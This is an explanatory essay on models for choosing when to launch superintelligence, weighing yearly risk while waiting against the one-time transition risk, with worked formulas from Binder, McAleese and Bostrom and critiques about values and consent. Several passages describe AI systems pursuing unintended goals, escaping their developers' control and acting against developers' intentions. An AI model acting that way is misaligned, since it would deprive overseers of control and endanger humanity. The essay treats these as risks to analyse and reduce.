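# When to build superintelligence: models that weigh yearly risk while waiting against the one-time risk of the transition

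## What does it mean to trade yearly risk against a one-time risk?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, including scientific research and political strategy. Nobody has built it yet, though several companies are trying. Many writers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that roughly matches humans across cognitive tasks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), uses both terms without defining either precisely, because its argument does not depend on where the line between them falls.

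If people can build superintelligence at all, they have to decide when. Launching it early means relying on whatever safety methods exist at that point, and the result could be human extinction. Waiting means more years in which people die of disease and old age, and in which a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could do enormous damage. A handful of philosophers and economists have put both dangers into one equation and solved for the best date. Most of them make a large assumption, which the simplest models need, that a single decision-maker, either humanity as a whole or a regulator acting for it, is free to choose the date.

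Bostrom compares the choice of when to build superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding when to have bypass surgery. Without surgery, the patient runs a small risk of a fatal cardiac event every day, and the daily risks add up. Surgery might kill the patient, but success would bring many more years in better health, and a more skilful surgeon might become available later. Bostrom offers this analogy in place of the more common comparison of building AGI to Russian roulette, because a person can stay safe by refusing to play roulette, while every path open to humanity carries some danger.

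### Danger at the launch, danger before it

The danger at the launch is mainly loss of control. The economist Li Gan argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that this danger rises with capability, because a more capable model is more likely to pursue goals its developers never intended and better able to escape their control. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), compared humans with chimpanzees in an interview with Andy Fitch. Chimpanzees are fairly intelligent, but humans control their fate because humans think better, and Ord suggested that a machine that outperforms people at almost every task might leave humanity in a similar position. He added that humanity would have no chance to learn from such a disaster. This kind of outcome is usually called an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's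 prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

Modellers treat the danger of the transition as a single probability at one moment, partly because the outcome would largely determine later existential risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that total existential risk would probably stop rising after superintelligence is launched, because either a catastrophe would already have happened or the superintelligence could prevent later ones.

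The years before the launch have dangers of their own. AI systems well short of superintelligence could help a small group design a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid, and states could fight a major war. In the interview with Fitch, Ord guessed that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century, since great-power rivalry produced the atomic bomb and then the nuclear escalation of the Cold War. *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord's update some four years after the book, reviews nuclear weapons and pandemics alongside two other large risks, climate change and AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that puts the natural risk of human extinction below one in 870,000 a year, so nearly all the extinction risk of the waiting years comes from people.

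Those who favour an early launch expect success to reduce these dangers. Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence, one that pursues the goals people intended, could counter new bioweapons and help states avoid war. If success didn't reduce these dangers, wars and pandemics would be no reason to hurry, because they would threaten the world just as much after the launch as before.

### State risk and step risk

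Bostrom named the two kinds of risk in chapter 14 of an earlier book, *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in some condition and grows with the time spent there, while a step risk comes from moving into a new condition and ends when the move is complete. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, credits Bostrom but cites a 2013 talk by Nick Beckstead that already mentions the distinction. Ord calls step risk "transition risk" in chapter 7 of *The Precipice*. Interim risk, the danger that builds up while the world waits for superintelligence, is a state risk.

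An asteroid strike is the standard example of a state risk. Unless someone develops a way to deflect asteroids, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is an extra year in which it could happen. The standard example of a step risk is the launch of a superintelligence. Its danger depends on how well people have prepared, and perhaps hardly at all on how long the step takes. Bostrom's 2014 book compares this to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the risk.

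Waiting lowers a transition risk only if something useful happens during the wait, so the EA Forum entry seems right to find no general presumption for or against postponing transitions. Fitch offered a less guarded rule of thumb when putting the question to Ord, describing state risks as things to meet as fast as possible and transition risks as things to manage sustainably.

For AI, the useful progress during a delay would be on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* acknowledges that delay allows more time for this work but lists two drawbacks. Natural and man-made state risks keep accumulating, and other new technologies that arrive in the meantime bring their own step risks. The simplest timing models don't treat those technologies separately and instead combine all the risks of waiting into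 one constant yearly rate.

The EA Forum entry also concludes that most existential risk must come from transitions, because natural risks tend to be state risks, man-made risks tend to be step risks, and the man-made ones are much larger. Nuclear war weakens this argument. It is man-made, but its danger lasts as long as the arsenals do, so *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* counts it as a state risk. Still, Bostrom thought in 2014 that the state risk of remaining in the pre-AI world was low compared with the step risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on his book. Someone who agrees, and who also thinks preparation reduces the step risk, will be inclined to wait.

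### From a yearly rate to a probability

To compare the two dangers, modellers need them in the same units. They start from the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The condition is needed because the catastrophe can happen only once.

Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. If the rate is a constant δ per year, then after t years H = δt; if it varies, H is the area under its curve. The probability of getting through the whole period is e^(−H), and the probability of disaster at some point during it is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.5% a year for 20 years gives

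H = 0.005 × 20 = 0.10, and 1 − e^(−0.10) ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5%. Simple addition would have given 10%. The gap is small here, but it widens as the total grows, and a cumulative hazard can exceed 1 without any mistake in the sums. Gan, for instance, converts a 75% probability of catastrophe into a cumulative hazard of about 1.386.

A transition risk enters this arithmetic as a sudden drop. Anders Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, describes it as an impulse of hazard, a spike with no width, which multiplies the probability of survival by a fixed factor. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, a constant state risk makes the survival curve a straight line sloping downward, and a transition risk shifts the line down at one point. If the world waits t years and then launches with transition risk p(t), the probability of coming through both dangers is

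e^(−δt) × (1 − p(t)).

Suppose, for illustration, that launching today carries a 20% transition risk and the interim hazard is 0.5% a year. Launching now gives an 80% chance of survival. The chance of surviving a 20-year wait is about 0.905, so waiting that long without learning anything about safety lowers the overall chance to 0.905 × 0.80, or about 72%. If the transition risk falls to 5% in that time, the overall chance is 0.905 × 0.95, or about 86%. The two plans give equal chances of survival if the transition risk falls to about 11.6%. To reach that figure in 20 years, safety work has to cut the risk by roughly 2.7% of its current level each year, which would take it from 20% to about 19.5% in the first year.

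This calculation assumes that the hazard disappears after a successful launch. Ord's arithmetic in *The Precipice*, reproduced in the forum post *What is existential security?*, shows how much depends on that assumption. At a steady existential risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, and catastrophe would be practically certain in the end. If the risk instead fell by a tenth every century (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%), the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be better than 90%, because the shrinking risks add up to a cumulative hazard of only about 0.10, the same total as 20 years at 0.5% a year.

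So a risky launch can be worth a great deal if it moves the world from a constant hazard to one that shrinks toward zero. Sandberg points out that the date of a transition makes no difference to the odds of surviving to some distant year if the transition leaves the later hazard rate unchanged and is equally dangerous whenever it happens. If the transition reduces state risk, earlier is better, provided that going earlier does not make the transition itself more dangerous. With superintelligence, there is good reason to think that going earlier would make it more dangerous, so choosing a date means weighing that added danger against the state risk of waiting.

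### The four ingredients

Every model of this tradeoff needs the same four inputs. The right-hand column shows where each appears in the example.

| Ingredient | Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim hazard | δ | Yearly rate of disaster while the world waits | 0.5% |
| Present transition risk | p₀ | Chance that a launch now ends in catastrophe | 20% |
| Rate of safety progress | r | Proportional yearly fall in transition risk | about 2.7% for a tie |
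| What to maximise | none | The quantity that makes one date better than another | Chance of survival |

Binder (2021) built a minimal model from little more than these quantities. In that model, it is best to launch once the proportional gain in safety from waiting another year no longer exceeds the interim hazard. The rate of safety progress is probably the hardest quantity to estimate. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

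Choosing what to maximise is partly an ethical matter, and two views dominate the literature. One is the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, the harm of waiting includes deaths from ordinary causes, which Bostrom puts at 170,000 a day.

The impersonal view also counts people who may exist in the future. On this view, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would prevent all later generations from existing. Deaths from ordinary causes during a delay therefore matter much less by comparison.

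The choice of view therefore changes the meaning of δ as well as the goal. Under the impersonal view, δ is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe. Under the person-affecting view, it has to include each individual's yearly chance of dying from any cause. That chance is much higher, which is why *Superintelligence 27* describes the person-affecting perspective as favouring speed. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still recommend different dates. Bostrom's 2026 paper takes only the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal analysis for later, while noting that most earlier work took the impersonal view. A modeller can also report results separately instead of combining them into one score, as Gan does with the probability of catastrophe and the value of the AI services that customers lose.

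### One date for a gradual process

A real transition would probably not happen on a single day. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that there may be no specific moment of launch, only a continuous process of incremental advances, deployments and integration into the economy. He keeps the single date because it makes the structure of the problem easier to see, and he expects the main considerations to carry over to messier cases.

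That expectation is reasonable for the basic trade, but less obviously so for the exact number of years a model recommends. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) describes the coming transition as a reorganisation of whole societies, driven partly by unresolved conflicts in governance and resource use, rather than a single event or breakthrough. If that is right, p(t) combines many smaller risks that arise at different times, and safety research might reduce only some of them.

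Gan applies the same state/step distinction within AI development. A model in use creates state hazard because the longer it runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model creates step hazard, which depends on how far capability advances, not how quickly. Slowing down spreads the same gains over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. A complete pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but the models already in use continue to create state hazard.

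## How long should one wait in the simplest model?

Binder's 2021 model treats the transition to superintelligence as a single launch, which is easier to fit into one formula than a transition spread over many systems and years. A single planner can launch on any date. If the system turns out to be aligned, humanity reaches a good future and keeps it; otherwise, humanity goes extinct. Until the launch, the world faces an interim hazard of δ a year, which here counts only extinction. The planner wants only to maximise the probability of reaching the good future. The model is minimalist, as Bostrom says, and can be solved in a few lines of school calculus.

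### The break-even rule

The planner chooses the delay t to maximise the chance of coming through both the wait and the launch:

V(t) = e^(−δt) × (1 − p(t)).

One more year of waiting shrinks the first factor by a proportion of roughly δ. If safety research has made progress, the same year raises the second factor. Waiting pays as long as the second factor grows by a larger proportion than the first one shrinks. To put this exactly, take the logarithm of V and differentiate:

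V′(t)/V(t) = −p′(t)/(1 − p(t)) − δ.

While the transition risk is falling, p′(t) is negative, so the first term, which is the proportional gain in the chance of success, is positive. The planner waits while that gain exceeds δ and launches when the two are equal.

Because the improvement is measured proportionally, a given percentage-point gain in the chance of success is a stronger reason to wait when the launch is more dangerous. If the chance of success is 50%, a year that adds one percentage point improves it by 2%, so waiting that year is worthwhile at any interim hazard below about 2%. If the chance is already 95%, the same percentage point improves it by only about 1.05%.

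To get a date out of the rule, the planner needs a curve for p(t). Binder uses exponential decline, p(t) = p₀e^(−rt), in which safety work removes the same share of the remaining risk every year. Then −p′(t) is just r × p(t), and the break-even condition becomes

r × p = δ × (1 − p), which gives p* = δ/(δ + r).

Since the transition risk only ever falls in this model, p* is also the largest transition risk the planner should ever accept. The optimal delay is the time it takes to get there. Setting p₀e^(−rt) equal to p* and solving for t gives

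t* = (1/r) × ln(p₀/p*).

The present risk p₀ appears in the formula for the delay but not in the formula for p*. Two planners who agree on δ and r but disagree about how dangerous a launch would be today will therefore require the same level of safety and differ only about how long it will take to reach it.

Bostrom derives the same expression from a model of how long and how well people now alive will live. If future years count as much as present ones, the break-even risk in that model approaches m₀/(m₀ + r) as life after a successful launch becomes infinitely good. Here m₀ is an individual's yearly risk of death, whereas Binder uses the yearly risk of extinction. The expressions match because, in this limit, the value of the years lived before the launch becomes negligible and only the chance of surviving to a successful launch matters.

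### A worked example

Binder's illustrative figures are an interim hazard of 0.1% a year and a transition risk that falls at a rate of 10% a year. Neither is a measurement. They give

p* = 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 0.0099,

or just under 1%. Suppose that a launch today would carry a 20% risk. Then

t* = (1/0.1) × ln(0.20/0.0099) ≈ 10 × 3.0 = 30 years.

The logarithm is easier to understand as a number of halvings. At r = 10%, the transition risk halves about every seven years, and it takes a little over four halvings to fall from 20% to 1%. If the risk started at 40% instead, the planner would wait for one more halving, for a total delay of about 37 years.

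| Delay | Chance of surviving the wait | Transition risk at launch | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% | 80.0% |
| 10 years | 99.0% | 7.4% | 91.7% |
| 15 years | 98.5% | 4.5% | 94.1% |
| 30 years | 97.0% | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| 60 years | 94.2% | 0.05% | 94.1% |
| 100 years | 90.5% | under 0.001% | 90.5% |

At the best date, the planner has run about a 3% risk during the wait and then runs a 1% risk at the launch. The rule balances the risk that one more year of waiting would add against the launch risk it would remove. The total risks from waiting and launching need not match, so the larger risk from waiting doesn't mean the planner waited too long.

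Any delay between 19 and 48 years comes within one percentage point of the best result, and launching after 15 years does about as well as launching after 60. The 30-year figure therefore deserves little weight, even for someone who accepts every input. In this example, launching immediately would be a bad mistake, with a result 16 percentage points below the best, but the choice among dates a few decades out hardly matters.

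Launching too early is worse than launching too late by the same number of years. Launching 15 years before the optimum raises total risk by about 2 percentage points, while launching 15 years after it raises total risk by about 0.7. An extra year of waiting never adds more than about 0.1 points, because the interim hazard is the only downside of delay, whereas the first year of waiting lowers total risk by about 1.8 points. A planner who is unsure of the exact numbers, but thinks they are roughly like these, should therefore err on the late side. Waiting remains better than launching today for any delay up to about 223 years, when the accumulated interim risk reaches the 20-point risk of launching today.

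### When the answer is "now", or "eventually"

If the present risk p₀ is below p*, the formula for t* gives a negative number, and the planner should launch at once. With Binder's figures, this happens when p₀ is under 1%. If p₀ were 0.5%, for example, ten years of safety work would cut it to about 0.2%, but the planner would have to accept a 1% chance of extinction during those years.

Waiting also doesn't help if nobody learns anything from it. When r is zero, p* equals 1, so the planner should launch immediately however dangerous the launch is. For example, if the transition risk is 90% and will never fall, the chance of success is 10% today and a little lower every year after that. Many people will find this conclusion hard to accept. It follows from the planner's goal, under which a world that lasts for centuries without superintelligence earns no credit.

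For the same reason, if the interim hazard never drops below some fixed floor, the planner must launch eventually, at whatever risk remains. Waiting forever would make extinction certain, so a launch with any chance of success is better. The hazard also limits how long a wait can be worthwhile. A launch today succeeds with probability 1 − p₀, while a plan to wait t years succeeds with probability at most e^(−δt), even if the launch itself has become perfectly safe. No delay longer than (1/δ) × ln(1/(1 − p₀)) can therefore be better than launching today. For a 20% risk and a 0.1% hazard, this limit is the same 223 years, however fast safety research progresses. With steady progress, the best delay is far shorter. At r = 10%, it is only 46 years even if the present risk is 99%.

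None of this holds if the interim hazard falls towards zero. If it falls faster than the transition risk does, then after some point waiting another year always reduces the transition risk by more than it adds in interim risk. The model then has no best launch date, and the planner never launches.

The break-even rule compares each moment only with the one just after it. This works when the transition risk falls smoothly, but it can fail when the risk falls in jumps. Suppose the risk will stay at 10% for 20 years, until a breakthrough cuts it to 2%. A planner who looks only at the coming year sees no gain from waiting and launches now, with a 90% chance of success. Waiting for the breakthrough would raise that chance to about 96%.

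### What fails without each assumption

The model assumes that success is permanent and that no other danger matters afterward. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, by Stephen McAleese, makes the same assumption. A reviewer saw a case for a large reduction in other risks but no obvious reason to expect zero. McAleese answered that very low risk follows from the definitions of "aligned" and "superintelligent". Another commenter pointed out that governments which saw the new system as a threat to their interests would have reason to go to war against it. The definitions seem to leave this case open, since they mostly cover what the system could do, not how states would react to it.

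If success removes only part of the interim hazard, a planner who wants to maximize the chance of survival to any distant date should count only the removable part against waiting. If an aligned superintelligence would remove half of the hazard, δ in the formulas falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the optimal delay in the example rises from 30 years to 37.

The model also treats every failure as extinction. Some failures might leave survivors who could rebuild. If a failed launch destroyed only half of what was at stake, the planner would accept twice the risk, about 2%, and launch after 23 years. Binder also leaves out failures that might be worse than extinction, such as a future full of suffering. If failure were as much worse than extinction as success is better, the acceptable risk would halve to about 0.5% and the delay would again be about 37 years.

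The assumption that all successful outcomes are equally good may matter more. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that reckless development avoids every other catastrophe but locks in certain values, leaving the world permanently worse than it could have been. The philosopher Will MacAskill calls this a "mistopia". If each extra year of care raised the value of a successful outcome by just 0.1%, that would cancel Binder's interim hazard, and the planner would have no reason to launch for as long as the improvement continued. By contrast, a government worried mainly about its own survival would use a higher δ and accept a riskier launch.

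The weakest assumption is probably that safety improves with time alone. In the formula, a year of intensive research and an idle year have the same effect. Progress actually depends on researchers, money and access to AI systems that resemble the eventual superintelligence. If a pause cut off that access, r could drop towards zero while the pause lasted. The transition risk could even rise. Bostrom describes a pause during which hardware and algorithms keep improving, so that lifting it sets off a sudden advance more dangerous than steady progress.

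The model also assumes that the planner can build superintelligence at will, which matters less than it seems to. Some attempts might produce nothing, but if little is lost when that happens, that possibility doesn't change whether an attempt is worth making.

### Total risk as a function of arrival date

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) estimates how total existential risk from all sources changes with the date on which superintelligence arrives, without using optimisation. It compares how much a year of delay reduces the risk from AI with how much it adds to the risk from other sources.

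The model starts with a 50% chance of existential catastrophe if AI is launched in 2022. McAleese chose this figure to fall between Ord's 10% for this century, which presupposes serious safety efforts, and a guess of 90% or more for a world that had made none. Each year of research removes about one percentage point, so the alignment problem takes roughly 50 years to solve. McAleese calls these numbers very uncertain but thinks the right order of magnitude is enough, because existential risks differ by several orders of magnitude.

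That defence is reasonable when the comparison is with state risks. Ord's estimates for nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural disasters add up to about 0.003% a year. A year's delay would reduce the AI risk by about 300 times that amount. McAleese concludes that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk.

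New technologies make waiting riskier. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other man-made risks, including unforeseen ones, combine to about 8% for the century, close to the 10% for AI. An early superintelligence might help humanity manage these risks, which people would otherwise face unaided. McAleese therefore concludes that speeding up might reduce total risk if the danger from other technologies is larger than the danger from AI, or growing, and that delay is better if it is small or shrinking. On balance, another year of delay might well still help, but waiting for centuries probably would not.

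Binder's rule shows that the best time to launch depends on how fast each risk changes with delay, not on how large the two risks are. Spread evenly over a century, an 8% risk comes to about 0.09% a year, nearly the same as Binder's interim hazard. One percentage point of safety progress a year is about eleven times as large, even though the two century-long totals are similar. McAleese's threshold is also too low at the start. McAleese recommends acceleration if a year without superintelligence adds more than about 1% to existential risk, but when a launch has only a 50% chance of success, the break-even hazard is about 2%.

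However, an elevenfold margin leaves much less room for error than a 300-fold one, and being wrong by a factor of ten about the rate of safety progress would nearly eliminate it. McAleese also doubts that the other risks are fixed. Governments might slow dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, a policy that Bostrom named differential technological development. In Binder's terms, this would lower δ and so justify a longer wait.

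The two treatments differ most in the shape of the safety curve. McAleese expected diminishing returns to research, but drew a straight line on the guess that a growing number of researchers, and the increasing relevance of their work as superintelligence came nearer, would roughly cancel them out. The reviewer was very sceptical that cutting the risk from 50% to 49% would take about as long as cutting it from 2% to 1%. McAleese conceded that diminishing returns might have deserved more weight and later added an exponential curve to the graph.

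The optimal delay depends heavily on the curve chosen for AI risk. With a straight line and a total interim hazard of about 0.09% a year, each year of waiting lowers the AI risk by more than the hazard it adds, so the planner waits the full 50 years until the AI risk reaches zero. An exponential curve that starts at 50% and reaches McAleese's standard for a solved problem, 1 in 1,000, after the same 50 years gives an optimal delay of about 34 years. An exponential curve that instead matches the first year's progress, from 50% to 49%, falls much more slowly later on. The optimal delay is then about 120 years, and the launch still carries a risk of more than 4%.

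## What changes if the aim is to lengthen the lives of people now alive?

Binder and McAleese both look for the date that gives humanity the best chance of survival. Bostrom's working paper of February 2026 also weighs waiting against launching, but it maximises the number of years that people already alive can expect to live. The yearly hazard is then a person's own chance of dying. In the paper's basic models, this is 2.5%, 25 times the interim hazard in Binder's example, and most of the recommended delays shrink from decades to a few years.

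Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the exact figures. They are still worth working through, because they show which assumptions produce the hurry.

### Launch now or never

The simplest comparison is between launching superintelligence today and never building it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom supposes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties. That is about 0.07%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

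With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, if x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%.

If success added only 20 years, taking life expectancy from 40 to 60, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. Better health and greater wealth would raise both cut-offs. If each year after the launch were worth two of today's, the earlier cut-off would be 98.6% and this one 66.7%.

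The 97% figure marks the point at which a small chance of a very long life balances the near-certainty of dying today. Bostrom told one reader that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. The comparison also leaves out the option of launching later. At a 95% risk, launching today gives an average of 70 more years of life, compared with 40 without superintelligence. But if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, waiting about 15 years to launch raises the average to roughly 790.

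### The timing formula

To find the best delay, let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The transition risk declines exponentially, as in Binder's model. Someone alive today can then expect to live

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years if the launch comes at time t. The first term counts the years lived during the wait. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

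Now consider one more year of waiting when the transition risk stands at p. The person has a chance m₀ of dying and so missing a launch worth (1 − p)/m₁ years on average. In return, the launch becomes safer, which is worth rp/m₁ years, and the person gets to live the year itself. Setting the loss equal to the two gains gives

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), and t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

This has the same form as Binder's rule, except that it subtracts a small term, m₁, because it counts the year lived while waiting. With no safety progress, r is zero and p* equals 97.1%, the cut-off from the two-option comparison.

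Bostrom states safety progress as g, the fraction of the remaining risk that a year of work removes. The formula instead uses r = −ln(1 − g). The conversion makes little difference at 10% a year, where r ≈ 0.105, but at 90% a year r ≈ 2.3.

If the initial risk is 50% and safety progress cuts it by 10% a year, it takes 9.4 years to fall to the break-even risk of 18.6%. About a fifth of the people alive today die during that wait, but average life expectancy is about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. With Binder's interim hazard of 0.1% and the same safety progress, the wait would be about 38 years.

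Raising the 1,400-year figure has less effect than one might expect. One commenter complained that Bostrom could have picked a million or a billion years and obtained "launch immediately" for nearly every setting. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary but answered that the fuller models would not behave that way. Even the simplest model doesn't in this case, since an unlimited lifespan would shorten the 9.4-year wait only to 9.1 years. A much lower figure would change the result more, since the optimal wait would be about 19.5 years if success raised life expectancy only to 60 years.

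The death rate before the launch is a bigger problem. Bostrom chose 2.5% because a constant rate of 1/40 gives people an average of 40 more years. Most people die in old age, so many fewer will die in the next decade than the model assumes. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. The break-even rule depends on the death rate at the time of the decision, and at 0.8% it gives a wait of nearly 20 years instead of 9.4. The correct wait would be somewhat shorter than 20 years, because people now alive would be older by then and dying at a higher rate, but the constant rate clearly exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay.

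### One case, four valuations

Bostrom next changes how the planner values years of life. The table uses the same case, with 50% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, and adds each new assumption to the earlier ones.

| What the planner values | Optimal delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life equally | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| Later years less, by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
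| Life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

Discounting future years lengthens the wait because most of the benefit of success lies centuries away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a 1,400-year life expectancy is worth about 33 years of present life, and the ordinary 40-year one about 18. The long life is therefore worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much. If safety never improved, the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure in the first comparison therefore depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year.

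By contrast, making life after the launch twice as good favors launching earlier, because it doubles the value of success and leaves the value of waiting unchanged. But however good that life becomes, a planner with these settings should not launch immediately if the risk is above about 34%, and would still wait 3.6 years if the risk starts at 50%.

Bostrom points out that discounting, which otherwise lengthens the wait, can shorten it when life after the launch is much better, because an impatient person dislikes postponing the improvement. In this case a doubling of quality is already enough. The wait would be 9.2 years without discounting, and the 3% rate shortens it by two and a half years.

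The last assumption is that extra years lose value as a life gets longer. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. To represent this, he raises the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a typical value in health economics studies, so that twice as much life is only about 1.67 times as good. This makes a failed launch weigh more heavily against the gain from a successful one, so the planner waits an extra 1.7 years. Other values from the same literature give delays between 7.7 and 9.0 years.

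In this last model, Bostrom averages over ordinary deaths before applying the curve, so the planner is averse to the risk of the launch but not to the risk of dying during the wait. This shifts the result toward waiting.

### Why fast and slow progress both favour an early launch

Slower safety work lengthens the optimal delay only up to a point. In the simplest version, with an initial risk of 50%, the optimal delay changes with yearly progress as follows.

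| Yearly safety progress | Optimal delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 11.9 months |

When progress is fast, the risk soon falls so low that further waiting gains little. If progress is slow, each year of waiting carries a 2.5% chance of death and barely makes the launch safer. At 1% progress a year, the break-even risk is 69%, so a planner facing a 50% risk launches at once. The longest delay for this starting risk is about 9.6 years, which occurs when progress is roughly 8% a year. The delay in the earlier table is therefore close to the maximum for this starting risk.

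Very long delays require both a very high initial risk and slow progress. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 0.1% a year, the wait is 58 years. Bostrom's table also lists a wait of 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but this is a misprint. A reader who recoded the model found that the figure should be about 31.4 years, and the formula gives the same result.

Someone who puts the present risk at 20% or less would wait at most about three years at any rate of progress in the paper's basic table. All these results assume steady progress. In Bostrom's later models, research speeds up once the dangerous system exists and tests can reveal how safe it is. These models mostly favour moving quickly to that stage and then pausing.

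### Whose life expectancy?

Many people have far more or far less than the average of 40 years left to live. With 50% risk and 10% progress, someone with 10 years left would want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left would want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch, other things being equal, because they have less to lose and the old and sick cannot wait for better odds.

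Many moral philosophers think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Applying this view shortens the optimal delay, because it gives extra weight to the people who gain most from haste. Bostrom argues that this holds for poor countries even though their populations are younger, because their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

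The argument also depends on how age affects who counts as badly off. Giving priority to the old because they have few years left favours an earlier launch, while giving priority to the young because they have lived few years favours delay. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less, and more plausible to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, the people who do worst on that measure are around 80, because the young can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress, so giving priority to the worst off again tends to favour an earlier launch.

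The "full cup" view favors a longer delay. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living far beyond 70 adds little. Success is therefore worth less, even if it brings centuries of extra life, and the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, which could deny them the ordinary lifespan that the old have already had.

Bostrom thinks the view mistakes the usual conditions of old age, such as illness and loneliness, for the effects of age itself. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left, but weak evidence about whether a person's 900th year would be worth as much as their 30th, an assumption the long-life figures depend on.

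Another weakness of the priority argument is that Bostrom identifies the worst off by how people would fare without superintelligence. If a launch failed, children would have the shortest lives, and a prioritarian who judges outcomes by how the worst off actually end up would give their deaths extra weight, which would favour waiting.

The benefits of success also might not reach everyone. One commenter imagined only some 3,000 billionaires getting Bostrom's 1,400-year lives, which would barely raise average life expectancy above 40 years. Less extreme inequality is a bigger problem for the model. If one person in ten gained the full 1,400 years and everyone else gained nothing, average life expectancy would rise to 176 years. The two-option comparison would then favour launching at any risk up to 77%, although nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no benefit. Bostrom treats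 who would share in the gains as outside the paper's scope.

### What living people want, and whether they agreed

In a discussion of Bostrom's paper on the forum LessWrong, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the models count too little of human life. People want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand, but a total of life-years includes none of this. Kulveit added that the surgery analogy gives the patient no say, since a planner decides when to operate.

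Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for parents favours an earlier one, and in the paper he suggests the two might roughly cancel. He thought AI might help satisfy the wish to live in an understandable world by explaining things better, and noted that most people already rely on technology they don't understand. He set aside the wish for the world not to end, saying it belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which the paper does not attempt.

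This last answer has a large gap. Concern for parents may offset concern for children, but it is hard to think of a common preference that offsets the wish for humanity to continue. The analysis is supposed to serve the interests of people now alive, and they can hold that wish strongly.

The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar complaint in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) and adds the issue of consent. Häggström expects that ordinary people, asked what risk of being killed in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1%. Häggström considers it a kind of paternalism for an advocate of the calculation to reply that people misunderstand their own interests, and does not favour such paternalism when it means accepting a 95% chance that everyone dies. Requiring everybody's consent would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for the agreement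 of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

Bostrom's reply to Kulveit comes closest to an answer. He wrote that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that the same is true of AI regardless of who ought to decide. He expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally optimal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks the practical question is how to nudge them. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the analogy still fails because a patient can refuse surgery, while nobody could opt out of a launch.

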